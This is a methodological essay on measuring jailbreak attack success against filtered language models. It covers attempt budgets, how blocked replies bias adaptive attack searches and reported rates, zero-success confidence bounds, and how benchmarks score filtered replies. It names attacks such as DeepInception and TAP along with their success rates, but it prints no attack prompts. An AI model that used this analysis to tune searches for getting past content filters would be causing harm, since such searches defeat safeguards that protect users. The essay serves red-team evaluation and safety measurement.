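When a system has a content filter, the tester has to decide whether blocked attempts count toward the attempt budget. Suppose the filter blocks 80% of attempts and 10% of the answers that get through are harmful, so each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer. With a budget of 25 independent attempts per goal, the chance of at least one success is about 40%. If blocked attempts don't count and the search continues until it has 25 answers, the same attack on the same system takes about 125 prompts per goal and has a 93% chance of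 success. When testing a deployed system, it is usually better to count blocked attempts, because a real attacker also spends time and money on them.

Changing the budget can also reverse the ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, using 50 requests to Vicuna, an old open-weight model.

| Set-up | DeepInception | Rewriting |
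|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one reply) | 64% (up to 25 replies from five searches) |
| Revised | 66% (five replies) | 16% (up to five replies from one search) |

The rewriting attack went from leading by 32 percentage points to trailing by 50. Nguyen and colleagues point out that they cut the number of separate searches as well as the number of replies, so the change in budget may not account for the whole reversal. They also didn't repeat the full experiment. This test had no filter, but a filter that blocked one attack more often than the other would also give the two attacks unequal numbers of answers.

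Attack success rates must also use the same unit, such as prompts or responses, to be comparable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the published evaluation of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses for each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

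### Search bias and counting bias

A blocked attempt can affect the reported rate through the search and again through the final count. The earlier bandit example, in which a program chose between the heavily filtered strategy A and the lightly filtered B, makes it possible to separate the two effects. After 1,000 attempts, a search that scored blocks as zeros would have tried A about 230 times and B about 770 times. One that left blocks out would have tried A 900 times and B 100 times. Pooling each search's attempts gives these expected rates:

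| How the search treated blocks | Delivered success rate | Answered-only success rate | Model compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as zero | 16% | 22% | 32% |
| Left out | 11% | 40% | 65% |

Counting bias is the error that comes from using the wrong column for the question. Anyone with the full log can correct the delivered and answered-only rates by recounting, but correcting the compliance rate also requires an observe-only run. Search bias accounts for the difference between the rows. Recounting doesn't remove it, because the two searches sent different prompts.

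Changing how blocked responses are counted in the report doesn't remove the bias from how the search treated them. For example, if the search excluded blocks and the report counted them as failures, the delivered success rate would be 11%. The same system delivered harm in 16% of attempts when the search scored blocks as zero, so the lower rate wouldn't mean that the system was safer.

Reporting A and B separately solves the problem in this example, because each strategy has the same expected rates in both searches. It doesn't help with strategies that a search never tried, which only a coverage map would reveal.

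### When nothing succeeds

A test with no successes also needs the right denominator. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true success rate. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If no attack succeeds in 1,000 valid attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 0.3%. If 900 of the 1,000 attempts ended in technical errors, only 100 are valid and the limit rises to about 3%. Reporting "no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts" would then imply a limit one-tenth of the correct one.

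Blocks have a different effect. Suppose 100 attempts got harmless answers, and consider what could have happened to the other 900.

| The other 900 attempts | Upper limit on delivered success | Upper limit on model compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Technical errors unrelated to content | 3% | 3% |
| Blocks | 0.3% | more than 90% |

The limit on delivered success counts blocks as valid results, while the limit on compliance is a worst-case bound.

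Kaur argues that clean results can be strong evidence if the test is large enough for the rate in question. If a model's harmful-reply rate is either 1% or 0.5%, getting no harmful replies to 520 prompts shifts the odds about 14-fold towards the lower rate. If 90% of those attempts were errors, only 52 replies would remain, and the odds would shift by a factor of 1.3.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in an attack search, prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation.

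A search that adapts to each reply is a more serious problem. Kaur counts a hundred prompts, each written in response to the last result, as one trial. On that view, a search with 1,000 attempts and no successes is one failed trial, and the formula with n = 1 gives an upper limit of 95% on the chance that another search would succeed. The 0.3% limit would apply only to something like a fixed set of independently sampled prompts.

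One campaign can still be informative if the tester knows how well the search works. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same search on a model known to have the weakness. In Kaur's example, a search finds harm in 90% of campaigns against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one, so a campaign that finds nothing divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A filter can make that result much less informative. If blocks reduced the two rates to 20% and 2%, finding nothing would divide the odds by only about 1.2. The positive control should therefore run behind the same filter as the model under test.

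Readers can rarely make these corrections themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact denominator.

### How benchmarks count blocked replies

Published benchmarks differ in what they do about filters, and their treatment of blocks is often implicit. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compare a system's replies to plain harmful requests with its replies to jailbreak versions of the same requests:

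resilience gap = non-violating rate on plain requests − non-violating rate under attack

Across eight open-weight models, the share of violating replies rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. A blocked reply contains no violating text, so this measure would presumably count it as non-violating, just like a refusal.

If a filter blocked every prompt that looked like a jailbreak but ignored plain requests, a system that gave violating replies to 11.08% of plain requests would have a gap of −11.08 points and appear to become safer under attack. Three of the larger models did have negative gaps. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including that the models refused prompts because they looked like jailbreaks. They also warn that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe", and recommend reading safety scores alongside measures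 of what the system can do. The same warning applies to PromptGuard's 0% pass rate in Xin and colleagues' study.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five benchmarks, four of which use two AI judges to rate how harmless each reply is. The announcement gives no rule for scoring a reply that a provider's filter withholds. If the provider sends an apology instead, the judges would probably rate the apology as harmless, so the benchmark would in effect count the block as a failed attack.

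Kaiyom and colleagues discuss scores that are missing because the judge itself refused to score a reply. They tried several judges on replies from DBRX, one of the less safe models in the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged only 72.8% of them, while GPT-4o judged them all. Judges refused most often when the replies were more harmful, so the scores were not missing at random. Averaging only the available scores would have made the most harmful models look safer. Kaiyom and colleagues avoided most of the problem by choosing GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges, which scored nearly every reply.

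A benchmark can also exclude attempts before anyone sends them. Kaur notes that SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, has a Chinese subset that leaves out questions with highly sensitive keywords because of the filters on commercial models. Such a subset produces fewer blocks, but its results don't cover the questions that the filters were most likely to stop.

Some studies state how they count blocked responses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attack succeeds only if the monitor doesn't flag it and a judge finds the reply harmful, so a block counts as a failure.

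*Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tests a defence for AI agents on 750 attacks that had succeeded without it. If the part of the defence that analyses a request times out or returns unreadable output, the program retries three times and then counts the request as rejected. This treats a technical error as a successful defence, which is correct if the deployed system would also reject the request. Otherwise, the errors would make an unreliable defence look stronger than it is. The study uses the same kind of decision to measure how often the defence rejects legitimate tasks, so frequent timeouts on those tasks would also produce a high false rejection rate.

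### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have kept an attack search fixed and varied only how it treats blocks. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of replies and how the searches were arranged, but used no filter. Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP with and without Llama Guard, but treated blocks the same way throughout. It is therefore unknown how large the search bias is in a real attack search, though anyone with a complete log can calculate the effect of the counting rule.

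Search bias could be small in some systems. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, several rounds of adaptive attacks worked no better than repeating the first round. If a search gains nothing from its feedback, mislabelling some of that feedback can't do much harm. It could do more harm to a search that depends heavily on its scores, such as one that trains an attacker model.

The experiment would be simple to design. A tester would run the same search against the same filtered model several times each with blocks scored as zero, with blocks left out, and with separate records for the filter and the judge. Every version would have the same goals and the same limit on attempts, counting blocked ones. The tester would then replay all the prompts in observe-only mode and score the replies with a judge that none of the searches had used. The main difficulty would be the number of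 goals needed. With one result per goal, reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 goals for each version, and Mehrotra and colleagues used 50.
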